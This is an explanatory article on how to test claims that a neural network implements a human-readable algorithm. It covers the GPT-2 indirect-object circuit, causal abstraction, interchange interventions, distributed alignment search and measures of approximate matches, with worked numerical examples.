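# How to check claims that a neural network implements a human-readable algorithm

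## What is claimed when a network is said to contain an algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that no person chose. Engineers decide the form of the calculation and the training procedure, and training then adjusts the numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. Many of its best-known results are claims that some part of a trained network carries out a particular algorithm, meaning a procedure that a person could write down and follow by hand.

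The procedure need not be one that a person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, using a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. A claim about a network's algorithm therefore needs evidence from inside the network, because the algorithm can't be assumed from the task.

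### The parts of a language model

A network's weights are numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. The network computes them in a series of layers, each using the results of the earlier ones.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations, called the residual stream, for each token's position. The stream begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that the stream at any layer is therefore the starting encoding plus everything the components have added so far, which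 lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one (it "attends" more to some than others), then writes a transformed, weighted mixture of their contents. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the contents of one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

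A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as whether a noun is plural. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons (the individual units of a network) respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads. Researchers therefore commonly look for a feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour.

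### A worked example: indirect object identification

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, arrives at the answer. They proposed that it implements a three-step algorithm:

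1. Identify all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Claimed function |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
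| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to produce the same signal as the duplicate-token heads by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, lowering the model's confidence |
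| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are disabled |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. Only some of these groups correspond to steps of the algorithm. The negative name movers work against the right answer, which none of the three steps requires. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that these heads hedge the prediction and so limit the penalty for mistakes. The circuit also doesn't cover the whole computation. The team did not analyse the MLPs, but the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer.

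This is an early result on a small model, and a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, already found heads with more complicated behaviour. It remains the standard example because most later checks used it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for using it: the right answer is a single token, the sentences vary along controlled dimensions, and there are many earlier findings to compare with. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses the same circuit to evaluate AI systems that do interpretability research.

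### What a claim has to specify

A claim that a network implements an algorithm has four parts: the algorithm, an alignment map between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network, a set of inputs, and a standard for how closely the network must match the algorithm. If any part is missing, no result could count against the claim.

The algorithm has to consist of variables and rules for computing each from the others. "These heads deal with names" is not an algorithm, since it can't be used to predict what would happen if some internal value were different. The algorithm also has to be detailed enough. The three steps above leave open how the network passes on the fact that John is duplicated. It could, for example, pass on the name or the position where the name first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered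 sentences. Normally the logit for "Mary" exceeds that for "John" by 3.55 on average. With the names randomised and the positions unchanged, the difference was still 2.45. With the name kept and the position information reversed, it fell to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Position therefore matters more than the name, and an algorithm in which the heads pass on only the name would be wrong about GPT-2 small even though it gives the same answers.

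*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes an alignment map as a translation from the states of a network into the states of an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a toy network in which the algorithm's variable "the first two inputs are equal" corresponds to no single unit, but is true exactly when two hidden units have the same activation, so a unit-by-unit search would miss it. A map can also have too much freedom. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, cite an earlier proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm if arbitrary nonlinear maps are allowed. They treat faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation the network performs, as a property of the algorithm, network and map together. A claim must therefore specify which maps it allows.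 Wang and colleagues described their map in prose, specifying which heads write what, and at which word.

The claim applies only to a particular set of inputs. For IOI, these are sentences built from 15 templates, with the names in either of two orders. The names come from a list of 100, and the places and objects from lists of common words. Wang and colleagues tested sentences outside this set by inserting an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm removes both and has no answer. The model still usually prefers "Mary", but it ranks "John" higher 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary templates. This result would refute a claim about English sentences in general but not one about the 15 templates, so readers can't tell whether it matters unless they know which claim is being made.

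A standard of match defines what counts as agreement and how much is enough. The model's measured success rate on IOI also depends on such choices. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of sentences, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts its accuracy at roughly 80%. A network and an algorithm can also agree on average but disagree on individual sentences. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a claim is falsifiable only if it has clear criteria for success or failure, a stable causal unit and predictable effects of intervention, and many current interpretations fall short.

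Authors often leave part of this unsaid. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers, including the IOI paper, and found none with a dedicated section on the assumptions under which its causal claims follow. They object, for example, that Wang and colleagues never stated that their circuit includes every causal pathway. This objection seems a little harsh, because Wang and colleagues tested for missing components and reported that the circuit failed the hardest of those tests. Lin and Liu also picked the ten papers by hand, so the count is weak evidence of how common the omission is.

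### Decoding information, using it, and implementing an algorithm

Claims about a network's internals also differ in strength, and it is easy to mistake evidence for a weak claim for evidence of a strong one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that an observer can decode from information that later computation uses. They also distinguish between showing that a component matters, showing what it does, and showing how the components fit together.

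The weakest claim is that some information can be decoded from the activations. Researchers usually support it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. A probe can succeed even when the information it decodes has no effect on the model's behaviour. Sutter and colleagues give the example of a language model with an added neuron that is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe can read gender perfectly from this neuron, but the neuron has no outgoing connections and so cannot affect any output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. This might be possible with good enough equipment, but the pond does not represent the word.

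The evidence that would refute a claim of decodability depends on the decoder. The claim "a linear probe can recover gender from this layer" is false if well-trained linear probes do no better than chance on new sentences. That result would not refute the looser claim that the layer encodes gender in some form, because a more flexible probe might still find it. But flexible probes can succeed by exploiting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible, with probes trained on random representations as a baseline.

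A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner cite a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues on subject-verb agreement ("the keys are" but "the key is"). The researchers used a probe to find the activations associated with grammatical number, modified them, and improved the model's performance on agreement. Decoding alone could not have shown that changing this information changes the model's behaviour.

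If changing the number information left the model's verbs unchanged, that would count against the claim. One such result would not refute it, because the network may store the same information elsewhere or compute the answer another way. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the lead of "Mary" over "John" dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. To refute a claim that a network uses certain information, an experimenter also has to account for these substitutes.

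Disabling a component can have a clear effect without showing what the component does. Earlier researchers described induction heads as components that continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they raise the score of B when A appears again. In the IOI circuit, their output instead indicates where "John" first appeared. Disabling them would hurt the network's performance under either description.

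The strongest claim is that the network implements the whole algorithm, which means that it performs the right steps, with the right dependencies between them, as well as giving the right answers. (The next section gives the exact definition.) The IOI claim is of this kind. Its three steps predict that if the duplicated name inside the computation were switched from John to Mary, the output would switch from "Mary" to "John". If the network still answered "Mary", the claim would be false, however many ordinary sentences the network completed correctly. The evidence supports this prediction. When Wang and colleagues reversed both the name and the position information from the S-inhibition heads, the lead of 3.55 for "Mary" became a deficit of 3.16. But this tests only one of the dependencies between steps, on one family of sentences, and each of the others needs its own test.

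### Reading and experimenting

"Inspecting" a network can mean two things. One is reading its weights, or its activations on some input, without disturbing the computation. To read the weights of the name movers in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues took the encoding of a name from early in the network, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what a head writes, and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that name movers copy names, but it doesn't show whether GPT-2 small relies on them to do so in an IOI sentence.

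The other kind of inspection is to experiment by overwriting an internal value during a run and watching the output. Millière and Buckner describe the most common form, activation patching. An experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the one stored from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that matters for the answer.

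Wang and colleagues used both methods, but not for every group of heads. They had planned to check in the weights whether the duplicate-token heads detect that two tokens are the same, and whether the induction heads copy tokens. They omitted these checks for lack of time, so the evidence for the functions the table gives these two groups comes from attention patterns and interventions.

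## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Philosophers were asking what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation long before anyone looked for algorithms in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger and colleagues, traces one early answer to Hilary Putnam in 1967. On this answer, the system's states must map onto the states of a computational model so that the system's changes of state follow the model's. Many philosophers came to think this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers proposed a stricter one in a 1996 paper, *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?*, and in later work. He described a computation as a combinatorial state automaton, a machine whose state is a list of separate components instead of a single item. On his account, a physical system implements the computation only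 if it breaks down into suitable parts that affect one another in the same pattern as the components do.

Causal abstraction is a way to define "the same pattern" exactly for a network with thousands of activations. It treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, which match if they respond alike whenever someone changes an internal value.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, plus one rule per variable that computes its value from the values of others. The rule is called the variable's mechanism, and the variables the rule uses are called its parents. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, you can run the model by setting the inputs and then computing each other variable once its parents have values.

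Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children, chimpanzees and pigeons. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation. Two circles followed by two squares should get the answer "same". So should a circle and a square followed by a star and a triangle, because the objects differ in both pairs. If the objects match in one pair only, the answer is "different". With four inputs A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, an obvious algorithm is:

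- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, and otherwise 0.
- B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and otherwise 0.
- C is 1 ("same") if B1 = B2, and otherwise 0 ("different").

A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are the activations, and the weights are part of the mechanisms.

An intervention (in full, a hard intervention) replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Other kinds change the mechanism without fixing the value. If all four inputs are 0, then B1, B2 and C are all 1. If we then set B2 to 0, it no longer depends on A3 and A4, which keep their values, and C becomes 0.

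An interchange intervention is the activation patching used in the France and Germany example. The experimenter runs the model on one input, the base, and fixes a variable to a constant, which is the value that variable takes on another input, the source. Several variables can each have their own source. The imposed value is always one that the model produces on some input, which matters below.

### Constructive abstraction

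*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an alignment between a network L (for low-level) and an algorithm H (for high-level). The alignment assigns each variable X of the algorithm a non-empty group of network variables. The groups may not overlap, but some network variables can be left out. The alignment also gives each X a map, π, from the activations of its group to the values of X. The map may be undefined for some activations, but it must reach every value X can take.

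These maps translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. Call that translation τ. They also translate interventions, because fixing the activations of a group corresponds to fixing X at whatever value π gives. Call that translation ω. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

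Here Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the complete state that results. If the equation holds, intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same state as translating the intervention and performing it on the algorithm. The equation covers every variable of the algorithm, including the intermediate ones, and a single mismatch refutes it. For trained networks, researchers usually report a graded score instead of pass or fail, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

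Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment amounts to three successive simplifications: dropping the leftover neurons, merging each group into one variable, and then merging activations that count as the same value. An algorithm therefore always omits detail, and the equation holds only if the omitted detail makes no difference to the remaining variables.

### A network built by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small network for the same-or-different task. It has four inputs x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The network computes a layer's sums by multiplying the previous layer's activations by a weight matrix, which has one column for each unit in the new layer. The ReLU function then turns negative sums into 0 and leaves the others alone.

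```
W1 =  1  -1   0   0     W2 =  1  -1   1   0     W3 =   1
     -1   1   0   0           1  -1   1   0            1
      0   0   1  -1          -1   1   0   1          -0.99
      0   0  -1   1          -1   1   0   1          -0.99
```

The first two units of the first hidden layer hold ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). At most one of them is above zero, and their sum is the distance between x1 and x2. Call this distance a = |x1 − x2|. The other two units do the same for the second pair, with b = |x3 − x4|. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. Its first two units add up to |a − b|, so the output is

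ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

and an output of 0 means "same". With 0/1 inputs there are four cases.

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Sum before the final ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Different |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Different |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Same |

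The network is right in all four cases. The minus signs in W3 are essential, although some copies of the paper show these weights as +0.99. With plus signs, the output in the last row before the ReLU would be 1.98, which is 3.96 higher, and the network would wrongly answer "different". A larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* also subtracts these two terms.

In the alignment, each A corresponds to one input and C to the output. B1 corresponds to the first two units of the first hidden layer, and is 1 when their activations are equal. B2 corresponds to the other two units in the same way. No variable corresponds to the second hidden layer.

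We can test this by hand with (0, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 0, 1) as the source. On the base, the first hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0), the second is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 0.01, so the answer is "different". On the source, the hidden layers are (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the answer is also "different". If we then run the base with the first two units of the first hidden layer held at their source values, 0 and 0, both hidden layers and the output become 0, and the answer changes to "same".

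The algorithm gives the same result. On the base, B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, so C is 0. Taking B1 from the source sets it to 1, and C becomes 1. The original answers for the base and the source were both "different", so the network can't have got the new answer by copying the source's.

The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source, but we don't have to run them all. The first two rows of W2 are identical, so the second layer depends on the first two hidden units only through their sum, a. An interchange on these units therefore combines the source's a with the base's b. The table covers every such combination, so all 256 pairs agree with the algorithm. The same reasoning works for B2.

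### How the match depends on the inputs

The agreement holds for activations that the network can produce. Suppose an experimenter sets the first two hidden units to 1 and 1, with the second pair the same. The two activations are equal, so by the rule above B1 is 1 and the algorithm answers "same". But their sum is 2, so the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and answers "different". No input produces this state, because one of the two units is always 0. Geiger and colleagues therefore limit constructive abstraction to interventions that produce states the model can reach on its inputs, and the alignment map has to be undefined for (1, 1).

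The match also depends on which inputs count. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the network makes mistakes. Suppose both pairs differ and a is larger than b. The sum before the final ReLU is then

(a − b) − 0.99(a + b) = 0.01a − 1.99b

which is above zero whenever b is less than a/199. On the input (1, 0, 0.004, 0), a is 1, b is 0.004 and the output is about 0.002. The network answers "different", although both pairs differ and the right answer is "same".

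No choice of weights would fix this. As b shrinks towards 0 with a fixed at 1, the right answer stays "same" until b reaches 0, where it flips. The network's output changes continuously with its inputs, so if it is 0 for every positive b, it must also be 0 when b is 0, where that answer is wrong. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* avoids the problem because its inputs are built from only three shapes, each with a fixed numerical code. This gives 81 possible inputs, and Geiger and colleagues supply code to verify that the algorithm matches the network on all of them and on every interchange intervention.

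A slightly different set of inputs shows why correct behaviour isn't enough. If each input's four values are drawn only from 0 and 1, or only from 0 and 0.004, the hand-built network answers every input correctly, because both distances within an input are on the same scale. With (0.004, 0, 0.004, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 1, 0) as the source, the answer is "same" and B1 is 0 for both inputs, so interchanging B1 changes nothing in the algorithm. But in the network, the interchange combines a = 1 with b = 0.004, and the answer becomes "different". The network therefore solves the task perfectly on this set of inputs without implementing the algorithm, at least under this alignment.

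### Changing coordinates

People chose the hand-built network's weights so that each variable has its own neurons, but a network that learns the same task by gradient descent rarely ends up that way. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Smolensky knew in the 1980s that variables tend to share neurons. Training does little to discourage this, because each neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the current layer and can use a value spread over many neurons as easily as one stored in a single neuron.

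Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the effect in a network that computes AND, where the answer is true only if both inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The output is h1 + h2 − 1.8, and the answer is true if this is above zero. The output is 0.08 when both inputs are 1 and negative otherwise, so the network is always right. The algorithm stores the first input in a variable V1 and the second in V2, then combines them.

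Suppose V1 corresponds to h1 and V2 to h2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, interchanging V1 makes both variables true in the algorithm, so the algorithm's answer is true. In the network, the same interchange changes h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94. The output is −0.26, so the network's answer is false and the alignment fails.

The trouble is that h1 and h2 are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit contains some of both. Rotating back gives two new coordinates:

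- y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2, which equals x1
- y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2, which equals x2

To interchange y1 instead, the experimenter rotates the base's hidden activations into the new coordinates, replaces y1 with the source's value, 1, and rotates back. The hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, the output is 0.08, and the answer is true, as the algorithm predicts. The network is the same as before, but describing its hidden state in new coordinates changes which interventions the experimenter performs.

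In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues call this kind of redescription a translation. A translation is any one-to-one map from the complete states of a model to the complete states of a new set of variables, so it loses no information. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network. They propose that a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of it. They leave room for further conditions, since some philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, hold that a system's states must also represent something for the system to compute anything.

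The condition loosens Chalmers's requirement about parts. Under constructive abstraction, the part that corresponds to a variable is a group of neurons. After a rotation, it is one or more directions in activation space, which may involve every neuron in the layer.

Other translations stray much further from the original network. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the same-or-different task with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if A1 = A2, but nothing depends on it. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. A translation can still turn this circuit into the algorithm with B1 and B2 by renaming D1 as B1 and making B2 equal 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal. To set B1 to 1 in the original circuit, an experimenter must then fix D1 at 1 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that compares only A3 and A4. Replacing that rule looks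 more like building the algorithm into the circuit than finding it there.

Geiger and colleagues accept even this as implementation in a minimal sense, because it lets an experimenter control the network in the way the algorithm implies. But they acknowledge that many people would disagree, and they argue that such a match may explain little. Predicting what a network will do on new inputs requires variables that the network itself uses to process them.

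Unrestricted translations would match almost any network to almost any algorithm, and most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations. This restriction can be too strict. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol's position in the size of the activations and its identity in their direction, which no rotation can separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that had been found to store an algorithm's variable in this nonlinear way.

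### Distributed alignment search

In the AND network the right rotation is obvious from the weights. In a trained network it usually isn't. *Causal Abstraction* has a trained version of the same-or-different network, and Geiger and colleagues report that looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments*, learns the rotation from examples:

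1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated coordinates each variable of the algorithm may occupy.
2. Generate examples, each with a base, one or more sources and the variables to interchange. Label each example with the answer that the algorithm gives after the interchange.
3. Run the network on the base and the sources. Rotate the activations of the chosen layer, replace the coordinates of the chosen variables with the sources' values, rotate back, and let the network finish.
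4. Compare the network's answer with the label, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error.

If R is the rotation and h the layer's activations, the new activations in step 3 are

R⁻¹( P₀R·h(base) + P₁R·h(source 1) + P₂R·h(source 2) )

where P₁ and P₂ keep only the coordinates of the two variables, and P₀ keeps the rest. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout, so training changes only the alignment.

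Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaced searches through hand-picked groups of neurons. Those searches were slow, and they could not find a variable that shared its neurons with another. But a person still has to supply the algorithm, and DAS finds only the best place in the chosen layer to look for the algorithm's variables.

### Results with and without rotation

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the same-or-different task, using a random vector to represent each object. They trained it until it was perfect, including on vectors it had not seen in training. They then searched for B1 and B2 in each hidden layer. The table gives the IIA, with the network's best-scoring rotation in the first row. An IIA of about 0.5 is no better than guessing.

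| Alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neuron-by-neuron alignment | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Best alignment from brute-force search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

After a rotation, the first layer matched the algorithm on every interchange in the data, while the best match found without one was 0.73. The later layers may have scored low because the network combines the two relations soon after the first layer, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

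The comparison is a little less clean than the table suggests. The 1.00 is the best of three training runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured it on the same examples they had used to learn the rotation. They also didn't try every grouping of neurons. The brute-force search considered only neurons that are adjacent in the layer's numbering, and it missed the alignment that scored 0.73, so both methods could have missed a better one.

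A flexible enough search might also find B1 and B2 in any network. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on networks with random weights, which perform the task at chance. IIA did not rise in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The trained networks had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer, so the search's flexibility is unlikely to explain their scores.

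The team also tried two other algorithms that solve the task perfectly. One has a single intermediate variable that stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step. Its IIA never rose above 0.55 in any layer, so the experiment ruled it out, which no test of the network's answers could have done. The other algorithm stores only whether the first two objects match, and it scored up to 0.99. It is compatible with the original algorithm, because dropping B2 from the original and letting the last step compare A3 with A4 produces it. A network that implements the original therefore implements the simpler one as well.

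In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model, after further training on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The model decides whether the first sentence makes the second true. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the word in the first sentence entails the word in the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. With a learned rotation, IIA reached 1.00 at layer 9 of BERT's 12 layers.

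They then searched within the coordinates that DAS had assigned to entailment. A second rotation split these almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 0.98, into coordinates for the identities of the two words. So at layer 9, BERT was apparently still storing both words, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm does match, because the alignment map can convert each pair of words into a yes or no. But someone who read the variable's name literally would conclude that BERT had already computed the relation by this layer. In the same-or-different network, a similar search within the coordinates for B1 found no trace of the first object's identity, with an IIA of about 0.5, so that network had stored the relation itself.

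## Whether a match is exact or a matter of degree

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge in *Finding Alignments* that trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly. An IIA of 0.9 could mean that the network implements the algorithm with occasional errors, or that it implements a different algorithm that usually gives the same answers.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

To calculate IIA, an experimenter fixes an alignment and runs n tests. Each test has a base input b, a source input s and a variable X of the algorithm. Let N(b, s, X) be the network's answer on b when the activations aligned with X are held at their values from s. Let H(b, s, X) be the algorithm's answer on b when X is held at its value from s. Then

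IIA = (1/n) · Σ [N(b, s, X) = H(b, s, X)]

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 if they are not.

Even an IIA of 1 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the tests are usually only a sample of the possible ones. IIA also compares only final answers, so it misses interventions that give a later intermediate variable the wrong value without changing the answer.

### A network with one weight changed

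The hand-built network from the previous section matches the same-or-different algorithm on every 0/1 input and every interchange. One of its output weights is a 1 on the unit ReLU(b − a), where a and b are the distances within the first and second pair. Suppose we change that weight to 0.5 and leave everything else alone. The output becomes

ReLU(ReLU(a − b) + 0.5·ReLU(b − a) − 0.99(a + b))

| First pair | Second pair | Sum before the final ReLU | Altered network | Original algorithm |
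|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | Same | Same |
| Same | Different | −0.49 | Same | Different |
| Different | Same | 0.01 | Different | Different |
| Different | Different | −1.98 | Same | Same |

Each row covers four of the 16 inputs, so the altered network agrees with the algorithm on 12. An interchange on B1, the variable for the first pair, combines the source's a with the base's b. Each row covers 64 of the 256 pairs of base and source, so the network and the algorithm agree on 192 pairs, which gives an IIA of 0.75.

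A different rule, "if the second pair is the same, so is the first", keeps B1, B2 and their alignment. It changes only the last step, so that C is 0 when B2 is 1 and B1 is 0, and 1 otherwise. This rule matches the altered network on all 16 inputs and all 256 interchanges.

We could accurately summarize the table by saying that the network implements the first algorithm to 75% or that it implements the second one fully, but these summaries lead to different expectations. Someone who relies on the first algorithm will expect B1 to affect the answer whatever the second pair is like. In fact, when the second pair differs, the altered network answers "same" regardless of B1. The second algorithm gets this right and is no more complicated, so it is the better account in this case.

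The 75% also doesn't measure how much of the original mechanism survives, because with 0/1 inputs, any weight above 0.99 on that unit gives a perfect match and any weight of 0.99 or less gives 75%.

### Approximation on average and in the worst case

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern extended the theory to imperfect matches because they think high-level models in science are generally approximate. Their running example is a 2016 model of El Niño by Chalupka and colleagues. The model reduces a map of wind speeds over the equatorial Pacific to one variable and a map of sea surface temperatures to another, and its predictions only approximate what the detailed maps show.

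Their definition no longer requires the two sides of the equation for constructive abstraction to be equal, and instead limits how far apart they may be. Let d be a distance between states of the algorithm, x an input and i an allowed intervention. The algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction of the network if

d(τ(Run(Lᵢ, x)), Run(H_ω(i), x)) ≤ α for every i and x

(The full definition also uses the best match between the two models' outside conditions, but here the inputs correspond one to one.) If α is 0, the abstraction is exact. Otherwise, α bounds the worst-case error.

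Beckers and colleagues also define an average version, which assigns probabilities to the inputs and takes the expected distance, but still uses the worst intervention. A further version averages over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F can usually ignore the possibility of superheating one corner and freezing the rest. IIA goes further than either version by averaging over all the interventions tested.

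These choices matter a lot for the altered network. Here, the distance is 1 when the final answers differ and 0 when they agree.

- Averaged over all interchanges of B1, the distance is 0.25, which is 1 minus the IIA.
- If we average over inputs but take the worst setting of B1, it is 0.5. Fixing B1 at 1 gives a wrong answer whenever the second pair differs, while fixing it at 0 never does.
- In the worst case for both input and intervention, it is 1.

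The worst-case figure would also be 1 for a network that failed on one test in a million. That may be appropriate if a single failure is dangerous, but it makes the measure useless for comparing imperfect explanations. For people who care only about large errors, Beckers and colleagues offer another measure, the probability that the error reaches some size β under the worst intervention. They leave the choice of d open so that researchers can suit it to their interests, for example by giving no weight to errors in a variable they don't care about.

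A small difference between two networks can also translate into a large difference between algorithms. When the first pair is the same and the second differs, the original network outputs 0.01 and the altered one outputs 0. Their outputs match on all other 0/1 inputs, and their hidden activations are always identical. Beckers and colleagues prove that if a network stays within α of one that implements an algorithm exactly, then the algorithm is a kα-approximate abstraction of it, where k is the largest factor by which translation magnifies a difference. Here α is 0.01, but the answer flips completely, so k is 100. The bound is therefore 1, which guarantees nothing because the answers can't differ by more than that.

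### The argument that only exact matches count

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that a simple algorithm matches almost perfectly. On their theory, the network strictly speaking implements some other algorithm, which matches it perfectly. An argument for this strict view has three premises:

1. A claim that a network implements an algorithm licenses predictions about every intervention in its scope.
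2. If any of those predictions fails, another algorithm fits the network better.
3. A network implements an algorithm only if no other algorithm fits it better.

It follows that a network implements only the algorithms that match it exactly.

The premise about predictions is hard to deny for an unqualified claim, since a claim that allowed an exception for every failed prediction could never be wrong. But researchers can narrow a claim's scope. For example, they could limit it to the eight inputs whose second pair is the same, where the altered network agrees with the original algorithm on every interchange of B1. Beckers and colleagues think that leaving out rare cases is often the whole point of an abstraction, and note that people may take the ideal gas law to refer only to gases in equilibrium. However, a physicist can tell whether a gas is in equilibrium without first checking whether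 the law holds. If researchers define the scope by listing the interventions that worked, they can protect any algorithm from refutation.

Researchers can also weaken the claim to "The network matches this algorithm within α." They can still use this claim to make predictions, and a few failures don't necessarily refute it. The premise therefore implies that an exact claim needs an exact match, but not that approximate claims are false.

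A better-fitting algorithm always exists, since the network itself counts as one, but the better algorithm may need different variables. Beckers and colleagues give an example with three variables in a chain, in which X1 copies the input, X2 copies X1, and X3 copies X2. Suppose we group X1 and X3 into one variable, Y1, and rename X2 as Y2. Setting Y1 changes Y2, because X2 copies X1, and setting Y2 changes Y1, because X3 copies X2. An algorithm without loops can't have both effects, so every such algorithm with these two variables will give the wrong result for some intervention. To get an exact match, we have to give up the grouping, which may be what made the description useful.

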